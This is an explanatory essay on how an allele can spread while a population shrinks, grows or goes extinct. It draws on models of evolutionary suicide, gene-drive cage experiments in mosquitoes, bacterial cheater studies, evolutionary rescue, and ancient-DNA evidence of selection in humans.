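Selection can also drive a population to extinction. In 1932, J. B. S. Haldane used trees to describe how this might happen. A taller tree gets more light and shades its neighbours, so selection favours height. But growing wood uses energy that could have gone into seeds. As the average height rises, no tree gets more light than the others, and all produce fewer seeds.

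Dieckmann and Ferrière distinguish three outcomes of such a contest. In *evolutionary deterioration*, the population declines gradually. Hiroyuki Matsuda and Peter Abrams modelled animals in which larger individuals suffer less from competition, but a larger average size lowers the carrying capacity. If the advantage is big enough and the disadvantage small enough, body size increases forever and the population keeps shrinking. It never reaches zero in their equations, so extinction has to come from chance events, such as a harsh winter or a run of failed matings. In *evolutionary collapse*, the population drops abruptly to a much lower level, where chance events could again wipe it out. In *evolutionary suicide*, selection itself drives the population past a threshold beyond which it can't survive.

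Suicide by small steps can happen only if the population is still fairly large when it reaches the edge, so that it drops abruptly from a healthy size to extinction. Suppose that a bigger body gives an advantage over each rival but reduces births by the same number however many rivals there are. As the population approaches zero, rivals become scarce and the advantage shrinks towards nothing, while the loss of births stays the same. Selection then favours smaller bodies, and the population moves away from the edge. Mats Gyllenberg and his co-workers proved the requirement for one model, and Dieckmann and Ferrière give a simple general argument for it.

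An *Allee effect* can meet this requirement. This is the tendency of individuals to do worse when the population is sparse, for example because they can't find mates. Gyllenberg and Kalle Parvinen used one in a model of competition over body size. In simplified form, the growth rate per head is

R = b × N/(1 + N) − d − αN

where b is the birth rate when mates are plentiful, d is the death rate and α is the effect of crowding. The factor N/(1 + N) is close to 1 in a dense population and close to 0 in a sparse one. Take d = 1 and α = 0.01, with N in arbitrary units, and let growing bodies push the birth rate down.

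| Birth rate | Population with Allee effect | Population without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 98 | 100 |
| 1.50 | 47 | 50 |
| 1.30 | 25 | 30 |
| 1.21 | 10 | 21 |
| 1.20 | 0 | 20 |

Without the Allee effect, the population declines smoothly as the birth rate falls, and reaches zero only when the birth rate equals the death rate. With the effect, the population is still at 10 when the birth rate is 1.21, but cannot sustain itself at any population size when the birth rate is 1.20. Just before that point, individuals still have many competitors, so a slightly larger mutant does better than its neighbours. Its descendants take over and the population dies out.

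Natural selection can favour traits that make a population decline. In one model that Dieckmann and Ferrière review, animals live in scattered patches of habitat, and small local populations survive only if animals keep arriving from other patches. Travelling is dangerous, so selection favours staying at home, and eventually too few animals travel to sustain the local populations. In another model, a fishery removes a constant weight of fish each year. Fish that mature younger and smaller are more likely to breed before they are caught, so the stock evolves towards early maturity until it can no longer replace what the fishery takes.

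A single mutation with a large effect can cross the edge in one jump. Gene A could do this because its carriers can't sustain a population of their own, even though they thrive while other types are common. But TekhneMakre's example works only if the harm continues as the population shrinks. If gene A did its harm through crowding, the harm would ease as numbers fell, and the species could settle at a smaller size with every member carrying the gene.

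Variation may partly protect sexual species from extinction. If a population contains a range of body sizes when it reaches the edge of extinction, the largest individuals fail first. This leaves more room for the smaller ones, which can keep the population going for a while. Dieckmann and Ferrière expect such a population to stay close to extinction, and to get closer as its variation runs out.

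## Experiments that tracked allele frequency and population size together

Gene A and Haldane's trees are hypothetical examples, in which the writer decides how much harm the spreading type does. In a laboratory, researchers can release an allele into a population and track both its frequency and the population's size. Some of the most thorough experiments of this kind use mosquitoes that carry a gene drive.

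### A drive that sterilises females

The gene drives in these experiments contain a gene for Cas9, an enzyme that cuts DNA, and a guide that directs the enzyme to a specific sequence. The drive sits inside that sequence on one chromosome. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, Cas9 cuts the matching sequence on the partner chromosome, and the cell usually repairs the cut by copying the first chromosome, including the drive. A parent that inherited one copy therefore passes the drive to nearly all of its young rather than to half of them.

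Kyrou, Hammond and colleagues (2018), in *A CRISPR–Cas9 gene drive targeting doublesex causes complete population suppression*, built such a drive for *Anopheles gambiae*, a mosquito that carries malaria in Africa. It targets a part of the gene *doublesex* that is needed only for the female version of the gene's product. Males with two copies of the drive are normal and fertile, but females with two copies develop a mixture of male and female organs, cannot bite and lay no eggs. Females with one copy can breed, but in tests they had about half the normal number of offspring. Male carriers passed the drive to 96 per cent of their offspring and female carriers to 99 per cent.

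A short calculation shows why the drive spreads anyway. Let d be the fraction of a carrier's young that inherit the drive, and h the share of her fertility that a female with one copy loses. Males lose nothing. While the drive is rare, its frequency changes each generation by a factor of about

d × [1 + (1 − h)] = d(2 − h)

where the 1 stands for males and the (1 − h) for females. An ordinary harmless allele has d = ½ and h = 0, so the factor is 1 and its frequency stays the same. With d = 0.98 and h = 0.5, the factor is 1.47. An ordinary allele that did the same damage would have a factor of 0.75 and would disappear.

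The team set up two cages, each with 300 normal females, 150 normal males and 150 males with one copy of the drive, so the drive allele started at a frequency of 12.5 per cent. In every generation they counted all the eggs and picked 650 at random to start the next. This kept the number of mosquitoes roughly steady as long as there were more than 650 eggs, so the number of eggs better shows how the population was doing.

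In both cages, the share of mosquitoes carrying the drive rose from 25 to about 69 per cent in three generations. In one cage, every mosquito carried it by generation 7, and generation 8 produced no eggs. In the other, the share stayed at 65 to 70 per cent for several generations before reaching 100 per cent in generation 11, and generation 12 produced no eggs.

Mosquitoes can live easily in small cages. Hammond, Pollegioni and colleagues (2021), in *Gene-drive suppression of mosquito populations in large cages*, repeated the test in cages about 300 times as large, where mosquitoes of different ages lived together and had room to swarm. Two cages received the drive at a frequency of 12.5 per cent, two received it at 25 per cent, and two control cages received none.

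The drive spread slowly for the first 100 to 150 days and then quickly. Egg numbers fell sharply only after the drive's frequency had passed 90 per cent. The populations that started with the drive at 12.5 per cent died out 245 to 311 days after the release, and those that started at 25 per cent died out after 266 to 276 days. The control cages kept a stable sex ratio and still averaged more than 10,000 eggs in the final month.

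Egg numbers fell late partly because females need two copies of the drive to be sterile. If mosquitoes mate at random and the drive has frequency p, a fraction p² of females inherit it from both parents: a quarter when p = 0.5, about half when p = 0.7, 81 per cent when p = 0.9 and 98 per cent when p = 0.99. Egg counts also varied in the control cages, which makes a moderate loss harder to detect. Someone counting only eggs would have had little warning of the collapse during most of the drive's rise, even when the allele was already common.

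The drive in these cages is the closest real example of TekhneMakre's gene A. Unlike gene A, it spreads through biased inheritance and not because its carriers have more young, and people designed it to spread this way. The t allele in Lewontin's mice, which no one designed, spreads in a similar way.

### The drive that lost

*The creation and selection of mutations resistant to a gene drive* (Hammond, Kyrou and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier drive from the same laboratory, which failed. It targeted a different gene that females need to breed. Carriers passed the drive to more than 99 per cent of their offspring, but females with one copy lost about 90 per cent of their fertility. With d = 0.99 and h = 0.9, d(2 − h) is only 1.09, so the drive had little margin.

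Each of two cages started with 600 mosquitoes, half of them carriers. The share of carriers rose to between 72 and 77 per cent by generation 4 and peaked around generation 6. It then fell to below 20 per cent by generation 25.

The cause was a fault in the copying step. Sometimes a cell repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which can add or remove a few letters of DNA. If the number of letters is a multiple of three, the cell still reads the rest of the gene correctly, and the protein may work almost as well as before, but Cas9 no longer recognises the sequence. In generation 2, the original sequence made up 63 and 48 per cent of the chromosomes without the drive in the two cages. By generation 12 it had fallen to 6 and 0.4 per cent, and four such short mutations had largely replaced it.

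The team then tested females from generation 20 that carried the drive on one chromosome and a resistant mutation on the other. Of the 58 that had mated, 56 had viable young, and the average clutch had about 119 eggs. They passed the drive to 51 per cent of their young, close to the half expected for an ordinary allele.

Here the alleles that spread restored reproduction, so the fertility of the females carrying them rose along with the alleles' frequency. The drive had disrupted fertility, which affects population size but does not measure it directly. The benefit to the population was a by-product, as with other defences that spread because they help their carriers.

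Kyrou and colleagues chose *doublesex* with this failure in mind. Their target sequence is almost identical in closely related mosquito species, which suggests that most changes to it are harmful. In the large cages, cut-and-join repairs produced mutations in the target sequence, but every mutation the team detected left the female version of the gene broken, and none exceeded 1 per cent of the chromosomes without the drive. Allele frequency and population size therefore moved together or apart depending on whether a suitable mutation was available.

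### Cages in 2025 and 2026

Gene drives do not always spread, even when carriers pass them to most of their offspring. In *Assessing target genes for homing suppression gene drive*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested drives against several female fertility genes in fruit flies. They ran cage experiments with drives against three of these genes, using two versions of the Cas9 gene for one of them, and recorded both the share of flies carrying the drive and the total number of flies.

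| Target gene | Carriers at the start | Carriers later | Number of flies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stall*, first cage | 59% | 90% by generation 4, then slightly lower | grew, then fell to zero by generation 7 |
| *stall*, second cage | about 20% | about 20% | no apparent effect |
| *nox* | about 20% | little change | no apparent effect |
| *oct*, first Cas9 version | about 20% | slightly higher | fluctuated but survived |
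| *oct*, second Cas9 version | about 20% | 50%, then about 33% | no apparent effect |

In the last cage, a harmful allele more than doubled in frequency without visibly reducing the population. In the cage that died out, the number of flies was still growing while the drive spread. Xu and colleagues suspect that an Allee effect helped to eliminate that population. When too few flies laid eggs on the food, bacteria or fungi overgrew it and often killed the larvae.

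They attribute the other failures to low fertility in female carriers, which they estimated at 20 to 32 per cent of normal, compared with 68 per cent in the cage that died out. The high starting frequency probably mattered too. The experiment can't separate these causes, because most combinations had only one cage and populations ranged from 329 to 2,000 flies.

Strampelli, Willis and colleagues (2025), in *A male-drive female-sterile system*, deliberately built a drive that cannot sustain itself. Setting d(2 − h) equal to 1 gives the greatest loss of female fertility at which a drive can still spread, h = 2 − 1/d. Males carrying the drive pass the allele to 99.55 per cent of their young, so the limit is also about 99.55 per cent. A single copy makes a female completely sterile (h = 1), which is just over the limit.

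Researchers kept two populations of 400 mosquitoes and, starting in the fourth generation, added 100 carrier males to each population every generation. After three releases, they split each population in two and stopped the releases in one half. In both cages where releases continued, every mosquito carried the allele after the eighth release, no fertile females remained and the population collapsed. Both populations that stopped receiving releases survived.

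Allele frequency reached 100 per cent in these cages because researchers kept adding the allele. The *doublesex* cages of 2018 ended with the same frequency and headcount, so only the cages without further releases show that selection did not cause the increase here.

### Bacteria that stop making an enzyme

Harmful alleles can also arise by ordinary mutation, unlike the engineered drives. The bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* can live on proteins too large for its cells to absorb. It releases enzymes that break the proteins into small pieces that any nearby cell can absorb. A mutant that doesn't make these enzymes absorbs the same pieces without spending energy and materials on making the enzymes. Microbiologists call such mutants cheats.

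Lynn, De Leenheer and Schuster (2024), in *Putting theory to the test*, grew normal cells and cheats with gelatin as the only food. The cheats hardly grew on their own, but in a flask with normal cells they rose from 1.0 to 4.3 per cent of the cells in 36 hours.

The main experiment used a *chemostat*, a vessel into which fresh medium flows steadily while the old culture flows out. At the flow rate Lynn and colleagues chose, the cells had to double every 5.8 hours to avoid being washed away. The researchers measured density by the cloudiness of the culture. Two cultures that started with only producers settled at a density of about 0.30 and stayed there for eight days, although mutation had produced a few cheats by the end.

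Four other cultures started with 10 per cent cheats. All four grew while the pump was off and declined after the researchers turned it on. In three, cheats rose to roughly 80 per cent of the population and the density fell too low to detect. In the fourth, the density fell to about 0.05, a sixth of the density producers reached alone. The cheats' share of that culture eventually fell, possibly because a producer had acquired a mutation for faster growth.

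The cheats levelled off at 80 per cent because their advantage depends on growth. They put into growth the resources that producers use to make enzymes, which helps them less when the food runs out and growth slows. The outflow removes both types at the same rate, so it doesn't change their shares, like the famine in the earlier example. Schuster, Foxall and colleagues (2017), in *Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat*, had proved for a simple model that such a mixture always dies out.

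Direct evidence of this kind is rare, partly because in an ordinary flask without outflow, cheats can slow or stop the growth of the population, but nothing washes the existing cells away. Lynn and colleagues note that many researchers have inferred harm to the population from the cheats' relative fitness alone. That inference isn't safe, because a mutant that helps everyone would also increase its share if it helped itself slightly more than the others.

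In one earlier case of collapse, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* cells formed a floating mat that fell apart early when too many of them did not help hold it together. Another case involved *Myxococcus xanthus*, a soil bacterium whose starving cells gather into mounds, where some turn into hardy spores.

In 2003, Francesca Fiegna and Gregory Velicer reported more varied results in *Myxococcus*. They mixed a normal strain with different cheats, mutants that formed few spores alone but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. They took each mixture through several rounds of starvation and regrowth, counting both strains after each phase. Some cheats persisted at high frequency with little effect on total numbers, while others persisted after a severe population crash. In some mixtures only the cheats died out, and in others both strains did. An early rise in a cheat's frequency was therefore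 a poor predictor of what would happen to the population, or even to the cheat itself.

### Fewer, larger cells

Evolution can also reduce a population's size without endangering it. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a common ancestor. Every day, researchers move one per cent of each population to a fresh flask with a small amount of glucose. They also freeze samples at intervals so they can revive an ancestor and make it compete with its descendants.

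*Evolution of a minimal cell* reports that fitness rose by 30 per cent and cell volume by 50 per cent in the first 2,000 generations. Fitness here is the ratio of the descendants' growth rate to the ancestors' when the two compete in the same flask. Chevin (2010), in *On measuring selection in experimental evolution*, warns that such a ratio is not a selection coefficient. A ratio of 1.3 means that the descendants double 1.3 times while the ancestors double once. The descendants then multiply by 2^1.3 = 2.46 and the ancestors by 2, so the number of descendants per ancestor grows by a factor of 1.23. In this report's terms, s is 0.23 per ancestral generation.

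Meanwhile, the number of cells at the end of the day fell in all twelve lines, below what the ancestor produced from the same medium. If the total volume of bacteria had stayed the same, a 50 per cent increase in cell size would have reduced the number of cells by a third, but total biomass rose, partly because the bacteria became better at using the waste products left after the glucose is gone. Biomass still rose by less than cell size did. According to *Evolution experiment with bacteria challenges conventional wisdom about size* (2022), Dustin Marshall and his co-workers later found that the larger cells grew faster without any loss of yield.

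The lines therefore became better competitors and had a greater total mass, but contained fewer individuals. One of Cannell's readers had proposed using body mass as an alternative to counting individuals, and here whether evolution made the population larger or smaller depends on which measure is used.

Selection in these flasks favours speed, because a cell that eats slowly leaves glucose for others. A later experiment varied how many cells shared the glucose. Researchers took bacteria from the start of one of Lenski's lines, and from the same line after 20,000 and 60,000 generations, and grew them in millions of tiny droplets surrounded by oil. In one treatment, most occupied droplets began with a single cell, whose descendants had all the droplet's glucose to themselves. In the other, occupied droplets began with almost three cells on average. Each day the researchers broke the droplets,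 pooled the cells and used a sample to fill new ones.

After 100 rounds, all six tested strains from private droplets produced more cells than their immediate ancestors. Three of the six also competed worse for shared glucose, one of them clearly. All three tested strains from shared droplets competed better, though only one clearly did, and their cell numbers had not clearly changed. The most productive strains took up glucose more slowly, wasted less of it and had smaller cells.

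A private droplet is in effect a small group of close relatives, and droplets that produce more cells contribute more to the next round. The result is therefore consistent with Masel's view that thrift can evolve through selection between groups. Both treatments used the same medium and the same ancestors, so a small change in the environment was enough for selection to favour higher cell numbers.

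*Experimental evolution of cellular miniaturization reveals a putative mechanism* describes yeast populations that researchers selected for small cells. These populations reached a markedly higher maximum density than their ancestors, but their relative fitness in direct competition was about 8 per cent lower. As with Sotala's moths, the small cells had spread because the researchers favoured them. Without that selection, they would have become rarer when grown alongside their ancestors.

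### Evolutionary rescue

The spread of an allele can also save a population. In *evolutionary rescue*, a population heading for extinction recovers because types that can grow in the new conditions take over in time. Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez demonstrated this in 2009 by putting yeast into salt concentrated enough to drive the original strain extinct. Populations shrank at first, and some then recovered as salt-tolerant cells multiplied. Large populations recovered more often than small ones.

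Much of the effect of population size is due to chance. If one cell in a million tolerates the salt, a population of 100,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one, while a population of ten million almost certainly does. N can affect p in this way, which gives some support to Cannell's interest in large populations.

An invented example shows how the two measures change during a rescue. Suppose 100 of a million cells tolerate the salt. Each generation, the number of ordinary cells halves (W = 0.5) and the number of tolerant cells grows by half (W = 1.5).

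| Generation | Ordinary cells | Tolerant cells | Total | Tolerant share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| 5 | 31,000 | 760 | 32,000 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 2,000 | 3,800 | 5,800 | 66% |
| 20 | 1 | 333,000 | 333,000 | almost 100% |

The ratio of tolerant cells to other cells triples in every generation, both while the population collapses and while it recovers. By generation 9, the allele has risen from almost nothing to 66 per cent, and the population has lost more than 99 per cent of its members. The salt caused that loss, and the population would have died out without the allele. But someone who stopped counting at generation 9 and had only those two figures could mistake the allele for gene A.

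Comparing trends can therefore mislead in both directions, and how N compares with a control matters more than whether it rose or fell. The controls were cages without the drive for the mosquito experiment and cultures of producers alone for the cheats. For rescue, the right control is a population in the same salt without tolerant cells. To measure selection, Chevin similarly recommends growing each genotype alone as well as in competition, because crowding and the presence of the other genotype can both change s.

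Selection can also raise production in populations that are not at risk of extinction. *Evolution Under Competition Increases Population Production* reports on three species of single-celled algae that evolved in competition with their own or other species. Between week 9 and week 17, the maximum total volume of cells rose by about 20 per cent, with no loss in how fast the algae grew when uncrowded. MacArthur would have expected this increase in production. However, total volume does not give the number of cells or the frequency of any allele.

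### From flasks and cages to the wild

These experiments show that an allele can spread while a population shrinks, stays the same size or grows. They don't show how common each outcome is, because researchers chose most of the alleles and conditions to produce a particular outcome. Strampelli and colleagues wanted to eliminate mosquitoes. Lynn and colleagues chose a food that bacteria can digest only with a shared enzyme, mixed the culture thoroughly and started with 10 per cent cheats so that the effect would appear within days.

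Wild populations often lack such conditions. Lynn and colleagues list several ways in which microbes avoid collapse, including toxins that kill cheats, enzymes that mainly benefit the cell that makes them, and groups that keep producers together. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells also gather to make spores, is an example of the last. Relatedness within its wild groups is so high that a mutant that ruins cooperation should mostly meet copies of itself and fail. Researchers found that high relatedness held such a mutant in check in the laboratory, and that cheats did not normally harm cooperation in a natural population.

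Cheating can also depend on how well fed the cells were beforehand. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* reports that in *Myxococcus*, a period of poor food before the cells gather can reduce or prevent cheating. Laboratory strains usually grow on rich food first, so a strain that cheats in the laboratory may not cheat in the soil.

Gene drives face different obstacles in the wild than in cages. Wild mosquito populations are far larger, so a resistant mutation has many more chances to arise, and mosquitoes without the drive can fly in from elsewhere. Kyrou and colleagues looked at the DNA of 765 wild mosquitoes from eight African countries and found one natural variant within their target, at a frequency of 2.9 per cent. Cas9 could still cut this variant in a test tube, but they did not claim that resistance could never arise at the target.

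No comparable experiment is possible with people. The small-cage mosquitoes died out within 8 to 12 generations, which for humans would take 200 to 300 years. The rise to eight billion people also has no control, because no otherwise identical human population went without farming or medicine. Evidence about which human alleles have been spreading has to come from DNA and family records.

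## What eight billion people shows about selection on human alleles

A population of eight billion shows that people have, on average, more than replaced themselves over the past ten thousand years. It does not show which alleles selection favoured, because growth multiplies the copies of every allele by the same factor. Researchers can identify the favoured alleles by comparing allele frequencies in DNA from different dates, without using population size.

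### Three alleles since the beginning of farming

A population of N people has 2Np copies of an allele with frequency p. If the population grows by a factor of G while the allele's frequency changes by a factor of F, the number of copies changes by a factor of G × F. G is the same for every allele in the species, so evidence of selection between rival alleles has to come from F.

The world population grew from an estimated five million in 8000 BC (U.S. Census Bureau, table of historical estimates) to 8.2 billion in 2024 (United Nations, 2024), so G is about 1,640 over roughly 400 generations of 25 years. Three hypothetical alleles show what this growth figure leaves out.

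| | Neutral allele | Favoured allele | Disfavoured allele |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in 8000 BC | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Share now | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Copies in 8000 BC | 1 million | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Copies now | 1.64 billion | 8.2 billion | 164 million |
| Change due to population growth (G) | × 1,640 | × 1,640 | × 1,640 |
| Change in share (F) | × 1 | × 50 | × 0.1 |
| Change in copies | × 1,640 | × 82,000 | × 164 |

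The disfavoured allele has lost nine tenths of its share but still has 164 times as many copies as before. Even for the favoured allele, population growth (a factor of 1,640) contributed more than selection (a factor of 50).

Estimates of the early population are uncertain. The Census Bureau's table gives a range of one to ten million for 10,000 BC, and PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* calls its own numbers "very rough figures". G would be 8,200 with a starting population of one million and 820 with ten million. The starting number of copies would also change, but the favoured allele would still have 50 times as many copies today as population growth alone would have given it.

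The selection coefficient depends only on the shares. The favoured allele's odds rose from 1/99 to 1, a factor of 99. If its advantage was constant for 400 generations, then

s ≈ ln 99 / 400 ≈ 0.0115

The disfavoured allele's odds fell from 1/9 to 1/99, so its s is about −0.006.

### Lactase persistence and ancient DNA

The best-known human example is lactase persistence. Lactase is the enzyme that digests lactose, the sugar in milk, and most people make much less of it after early childhood. An allele near the lactase gene lets adults keep making it. This allele was rare or absent among Europe's first farmers, but most adults in Britain and Scandinavia now carry it.

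Dairy farming could have increased the population without making the lactase persistence allele more common, because people who cannot digest lactose can still eat cheese and yoghurt, which contain less of it than fresh milk. Selection increases the allele's share only if adults who can drink milk raise more children than neighbours who can't.

Migration can raise an allele's share without selection. Suppose an allele makes up 10 per cent of the gene's copies among local farmers and 60 per cent among herders who arrive from elsewhere. If both groups contribute equally to the next population, the allele's share becomes 35 per cent. If it then rises to 50 per cent over 80 generations with no further migration, its odds grow from 0.54 to 1. That would correspond to a selection coefficient, s, of about 0.008, although drift could account for some of the rise in a small population.

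*Modeling the spatiotemporal spread of beneficial alleles using ancient genomes* models the geographic spread of the lactase allele and a pigmentation allele across Western Eurasia, using ancient genomes with known dates and locations. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) conducted a much larger, genome-wide study, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They tested 9.7 million variants using DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the neighbouring Near East over the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people from across the region.

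Their method starts from how similar each pair of individuals is across the genome. Migration changes allele frequencies at a great many loci at once, whereas selection on the lactase allele mainly changes that locus and its close neighbours. For each variant, the researchers fitted the equation

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + s × t + g

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the allele's odds, α is a constant and t is the date. The last term, g, is a random quantity that is similar in genetically similar people, so it accounts for the changes expected from migration and drift. The researchers then tested whether a nonzero s made the equation fit significantly better. If it did, the allele had tended to rise or fall consistently over time, beyond what people's ancestry could explain.

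The combination of alleles that predicts height in modern Europeans changed over the period. An ordinary regression gave a P value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ for this trend, but after the correction for relatedness it was 0.21, which is no evidence of selection.

Akbari and colleagues found 479 loci with a probability of selection above 99 per cent, of which 410 lay outside the HLA region, a dense cluster of immune genes. The signals they label include the lactase gene. At a looser threshold, where they expected half the findings to be false, they counted 7,689 loci outside the HLA region, which suggests that more than 3,800 are real. But they attributed only about 2 per cent of the change in allele frequencies to selection in a consistent direction.

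Most of the selection the study found was weak. Its coefficients are about twice the per-generation values because it measured time in units of two generations. On that scale, the hypothetical favoured allele, with s = 0.0115 per generation, would have a coefficient of about 2.3 per cent. The study's median coefficient outside the HLA region was 0.86 per cent, enough to take an allele from 10 to about 33 per cent in 10,000 years.

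One allele of the gene *TYK2* resembles the disfavoured allele in the table. Clinically significant tuberculosis affects more than 80 per cent of people with two copies. In West Eurasia, the allele rose from a frequency of almost zero to about 9 per cent between 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, then fell to about 3 per cent. Over the last 3,000 years, the world's population grew from about 50 million to 8.2 billion. If West Eurasia's population grew at the same rate, the number of copies there increased about 55-fold even though the allele's frequency fell by two thirds.

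Not all the alleles that spread were good for health as we now see it. An allele in the HLA region rose in frequency from about zero to 20 per cent in the past 4,000 years, although people with two copies are 19 times as susceptible to coeliac disease or gluten sensitivity. Akbari and colleagues suspect it spread because of exposure to infections.

These results are more informative about disease than about the motives that Cannell and TekhneMakre discussed. Variants affecting blood, immunity and inflammation were strongly over-represented among the selected loci, but those affecting behaviour or mental health were not clearly so. Selection on behaviour may involve so many alleles of small effect that few of them can be detected individually.

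The count of 479 depends on the researchers' threshold. Their raw test statistics were too large to interpret in the usual way, so they looked at how often the variants also affected traits in living people. This rate rose with signal strength until it levelled off at about five times the normal rate. They set the threshold at the start of this plateau, judging that nearly all signals beyond it were real, and simulations supported that choice. Only 18 of the 38 loci that earlier scans had reported outside the HLA region passed, mostly because the earlier methods had not fully corrected for population mixing.

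Most of the world's eight billion people live outside West Eurasia. *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA* (Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson, 2026) tested 7,244 people from Europe, East Asia, South Asia, Africa and the Americas and found 31 signals of selection. The study's smaller sample and different methods make this total hard to compare with 479.

### What population growth does change

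Population growth does affect evolution, partly by increasing the supply of new alleles. A given letter of human DNA mutates about once per 80 million copies in each generation. Five million people have ten million copies of that letter, so a new mutation would appear there about once in eight generations. Among 8.2 billion people, about 200 new mutations would appear there in each generation.

Growth also weakens drift. In an idealised population that mates at random, the typical random change in an allele's frequency over one generation is

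√(p(1 − p) / 2N)

In one generation, random drift typically changes the frequency of an allele carried at 10 per cent by about 0.01 percentage points in a population of five million. Among 8.2 billion people, the change is about 40 times smaller. Real drift is stronger than this because people usually have children with someone from nearby, and because some people have many more children than others.

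Population growth has left a large number of rare variants in human DNA. Each new mutation starts as a single copy, and a growing population loses fewer of these mutations. Keinan and Clark (2012), in *Recent explosive human population growth*, attributed an excess of rare variants to growth of at least a thousandfold over the past 400 generations. Earlier models had missed much of this excess, partly because they used samples of 62 people or fewer. R&D World's *Population Explosion Produced Surprising Number of Rare Gene Variants* reports that, with a sample of 10,000, the model traced the vast majority of rare variants to mutations from the past 2,500 years.

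The 1000 Genomes Project, which sequenced about 2,500 people from around the world, found far more rare variants than common ones. *Understanding rare and common diseases in the context of human evolution* puts the totals at about 64 million variants with a frequency below 0.5 per cent and about 8 million above 5 per cent, a ratio of eight to one. Standard theory predicts a ratio of about 1.3 to one for a sample of that size from a population of constant size with no selection. Population growth explains part of the difference, but selection also keeps harmful variants rare, and the sample combined many separate populations.

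Gao and Keinan (2014), in *High burden of private mutations due to explosive human population growth*, looked at how many of a newly sequenced person's variants were missing from a large existing sample. Models without recent population growth predicted too few of these variants, and adding growth improved the fit considerably. One of their two datasets came from parts of the genome where selection should have little effect. A genome-wide excess of rare variants is therefore good evidence that the population grew, but it does not identify the alleles that selection favoured.

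Growth also helps a new beneficial mutation survive its first few generations. Haldane's figure of about 2s assumes a constant population size. Otto and Whitlock (1997), in *The Probability of Fixation in Populations of Changing Size*, calculated the chance in a population that grows by a fraction r each generation. Each carrier then leaves an average of (1 + s)(1 + r) offspring, or about 1 + s + r when both are small, so the mutation's chance of establishing itself rises to about 2(s + r).

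With s = r = 0.01, this gives 2 × 0.02 = 4 per cent (the exact figure is 3.9 per cent), so about one such mutation in 25 establishes itself, compared with one in 50 in a population of constant size.

| Population change per generation | s = 0.001 | s = 0.01 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 1% | 2.2% | 3.9% | 11.2% |
| Constant | 0.2% | 2.0% | 9.4% |
| Shrinks by 1% | almost none | almost none | 7.5% |

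Population growth makes the most difference to mutations with a small advantage. At s = 0.001, growth raises a mutation's chance of survival elevenfold, while at s = 0.05 it raises that chance by only about a fifth. In a shrinking population, a mutation with a small advantage dies out because even its carriers fail to replace themselves.

A growth rate of 1 per cent a generation is realistic for much of human history. PRB puts the average between 8000 BC and AD 1 at 0.05 per cent a year, or about 1.25 per cent per 25-year generation. But as *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* points out, the growth has to be sustained. A mutation benefits from the population's growth after it appears, not from the size the population has already reached. Otto and Whitlock found that when a population suddenly grows by some factor, mutations that arose just before the increase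 become more likely to survive by the same factor. The United Nations expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, which would raise a mutation's 2 per cent chance of survival to about 2.5 per cent at most.

Population growth helps any new allele with a reproductive advantage to establish itself, whatever the allele later does to the species. If gene A, which has a 5 per cent advantage, first appeared in a population growing by 10 per cent a generation, it would have about a one in four chance of establishing itself, compared with less than one in ten in a constant population.

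Mutations from the recent population boom have not had time to become common. A mutation that starts as one of 16.4 billion copies, with s = 0.01, needs about 1,900 generations, or nearly 50,000 years, to reach a frequency of 1 per cent. Most of the favoured alleles that Akbari and colleagues identified were much older than the boom. About a third were the ancestral versions at their loci, and another third were roughly ten times as old as they would be if they had risen steadily at the estimated rate. Selection on these alleles must have changed over time, or they would have reached fixation long ago.

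### Variation in family size

Selection can act only if people with different alleles differ in how many children they raise. A high average across the whole population is not enough. In the following example, alleles A and B each start with half of the copies.

| Population | W of A | W of B | Mean W | Share of A after one generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2 | 55% |
| Stays the same | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 55% |
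| Halves | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Doubles, with no difference between alleles | 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The geneticist James Crow proposed measuring the scope for selection as the variance in reproductive success divided by the square of its mean, which equals the variance in relative fitness. The variance between alleles in the first three rows is 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0025, but Crow's measure is 0.01 in all three. It is zero in the last row. *The opportunity for sexual selection and the evolution of non-responsiveness to pesticides* explains that the index for a whole population is an upper limit on how much selection can raise mean fitness in a generation.

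Actual selection is usually far below the limit set by Crow's index, because much of the variation in family size is luck. In *Lifetime reproductive output*, van Daalen and Caswell (2017) modelled populations in which, at any given age, everyone had the same chance of dying and the same chance of having a child. The number of children still varied from person to person. With the birth and death rates of the Hutterites, a North American religious community known for very large families, the mean was 7.53 children and Crow's index was 0.15. With Japan's rates for 2009, the mean was 1.35 and the index was 0.69.

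The apparent scope for selection was therefore more than four times as large in the population with far too few births to replace itself. But none of this variation was heritable, so it could not have produced a response to selection. Suppose a real population had an index of 0.7 and the average effects of alleles accounted for 5 per cent of it. By Fisher's theorem, selection would raise mean relative fitness by 3.5 per cent in a generation. If they accounted for none of it, selection would have no effect, however many children people had.

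In the human populations that van Daalen and Caswell modelled, higher death rates increased Crow's index and higher birth rates reduced it. Falling death rates, which caused much of the population growth of the past two centuries, therefore tend to reduce the apparent scope for selection. The later fall in birth rates, which has slowed this growth, tends to increase it.

Selection can also change direction while a population is growing. Akbari and colleagues found that combinations of alleles that now predict more years of schooling became more common in West Eurasia, mostly before about 2,000 years ago. They also cite evidence that selection in Iceland worked against such alleles during the past century, when the country's population more than tripled. Schooling cannot explain the earlier trend, because most of the societies had no writing. Some of these alleles also reduce the risk of type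 2 diabetes, and the researchers could not tell which trait selection had acted on.

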